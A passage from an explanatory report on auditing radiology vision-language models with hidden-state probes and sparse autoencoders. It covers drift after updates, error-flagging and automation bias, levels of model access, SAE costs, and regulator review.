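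Hidden states could give a warning before a model's answer changes. For example, if the "Yes" score's lead over the "No" score falls from +3 to +0.2, the answer is still "Yes" but is much easier to flip. Measuring this margin requires the answer scores, which some closed products may not provide. A probe could also show whether an update had made a finding harder to read from a particular layer, which would help the developer decide what to repair.

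Comparing a model's internals before and after an update is difficult because the update can change what the internal directions mean, as Chopra's fine-tuning experiments suggest. An old probe or SAE might then raise a false alarm about a model that still works, or miss a new problem. The company should retrain the probe on the new version with the same labelled films, and check old feature labels before reusing them.

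The most relevant medical example shows the value of output tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan only had to remove the image to find signs that fine-tuning MedGemma for consistency had made it rely less on the X-ray.

Hidden states might also show that the films have changed while the model has stayed the same, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. Metzger and colleagues recommend audits after deployment that don't need labels, but they don't report testing one on a medical VLM. A new scanner could shift the hidden states without making the answers worse, so a hospital that detects a shift should label some recent films and measure the model's accuracy on them.

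### Flagging doubtful answers

A product could use hidden states to flag answers that a radiologist should check. The warning signals with the best results so far come from general-purpose models and photographs, so a company would first have to show that its signal detects errors in medical answers, and also that radiologists catch more errors with the flags than without them.

Suppose a radiologist catches 65% of a model's errors without flags. A new system flags 60% of the errors, and the radiologist catches 80% of those. If she also catches 50% of the unflagged errors, she catches 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% overall. If she is less careful when there is no flag and catches only 40% of the unflagged errors, she catches 64% overall, slightly fewer than without flags. Aidoc lists this kind of overreliance, called automation bias, among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

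The reader study the FDA recommends could measure this directly if radiologists read comparable films with and without the flags. Reporting only the flag's AUROC would miss how the flags affect radiologists' reading of unflagged cases.

### Who can look inside, and at what cost?

| Access | Who might have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Hospital using a closed product | Image swaps, occlusion, rewording, repeated sampling |
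| Answers and their scores | Customer whose supplier provides scores | Answer margins and some warning signals |
| Saved hidden states | Manufacturer or an approved auditor | Probes and reading SAE features |
| The running model and its weights | Manufacturer, or anyone using an open model | Patching, ablation, steering and fine-tuning |

Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical AI in Radiology* that some models remain proprietary and unsuitable for local use, but that many radiology AI applications can run on a workstation with a single graphics processor (GPU). A hospital with an open 4-billion-parameter model might therefore be able to save hidden states and train probes, though it would still need labelled films and someone who can interpret the results.

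SAEs cost more. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one on tens of billions of tokens takes 500 to 3,000 GPU hours, at $2 to $4 per hour. That is $1,000 to $12,000 for a single layer, although their own estimate for one SAE is at most $4,000. At these rates, all 34 layers of a model like MedGemma 4B would cost $34,000 to $408,000. A specialised SAE can be much cheaper, since the one for MAIRA-2 used only 34.7 million hidden states. Physicians may also have to check the feature labels, and some of this work has to be repeated after an update.

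A regulator could agree on an analysis with the manufacturer and receive the results, as it does with other validation studies, so it wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the weights. The FDA already encourages manufacturers to discuss novel validation methods with it before they submit a product. The manufacturer should commit to the layers, components and controls before it sees the results, because otherwise it could run many analyses and submit the most favourable one.

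The analysis also has to cover the version used in patient care. HOPPR lets developers lock a model version, so an auditor could examine the same model that a hospital uses. But it also lets developers fine-tune the model for their own products, and an analysis of the original model might not hold for the fine-tuned one.
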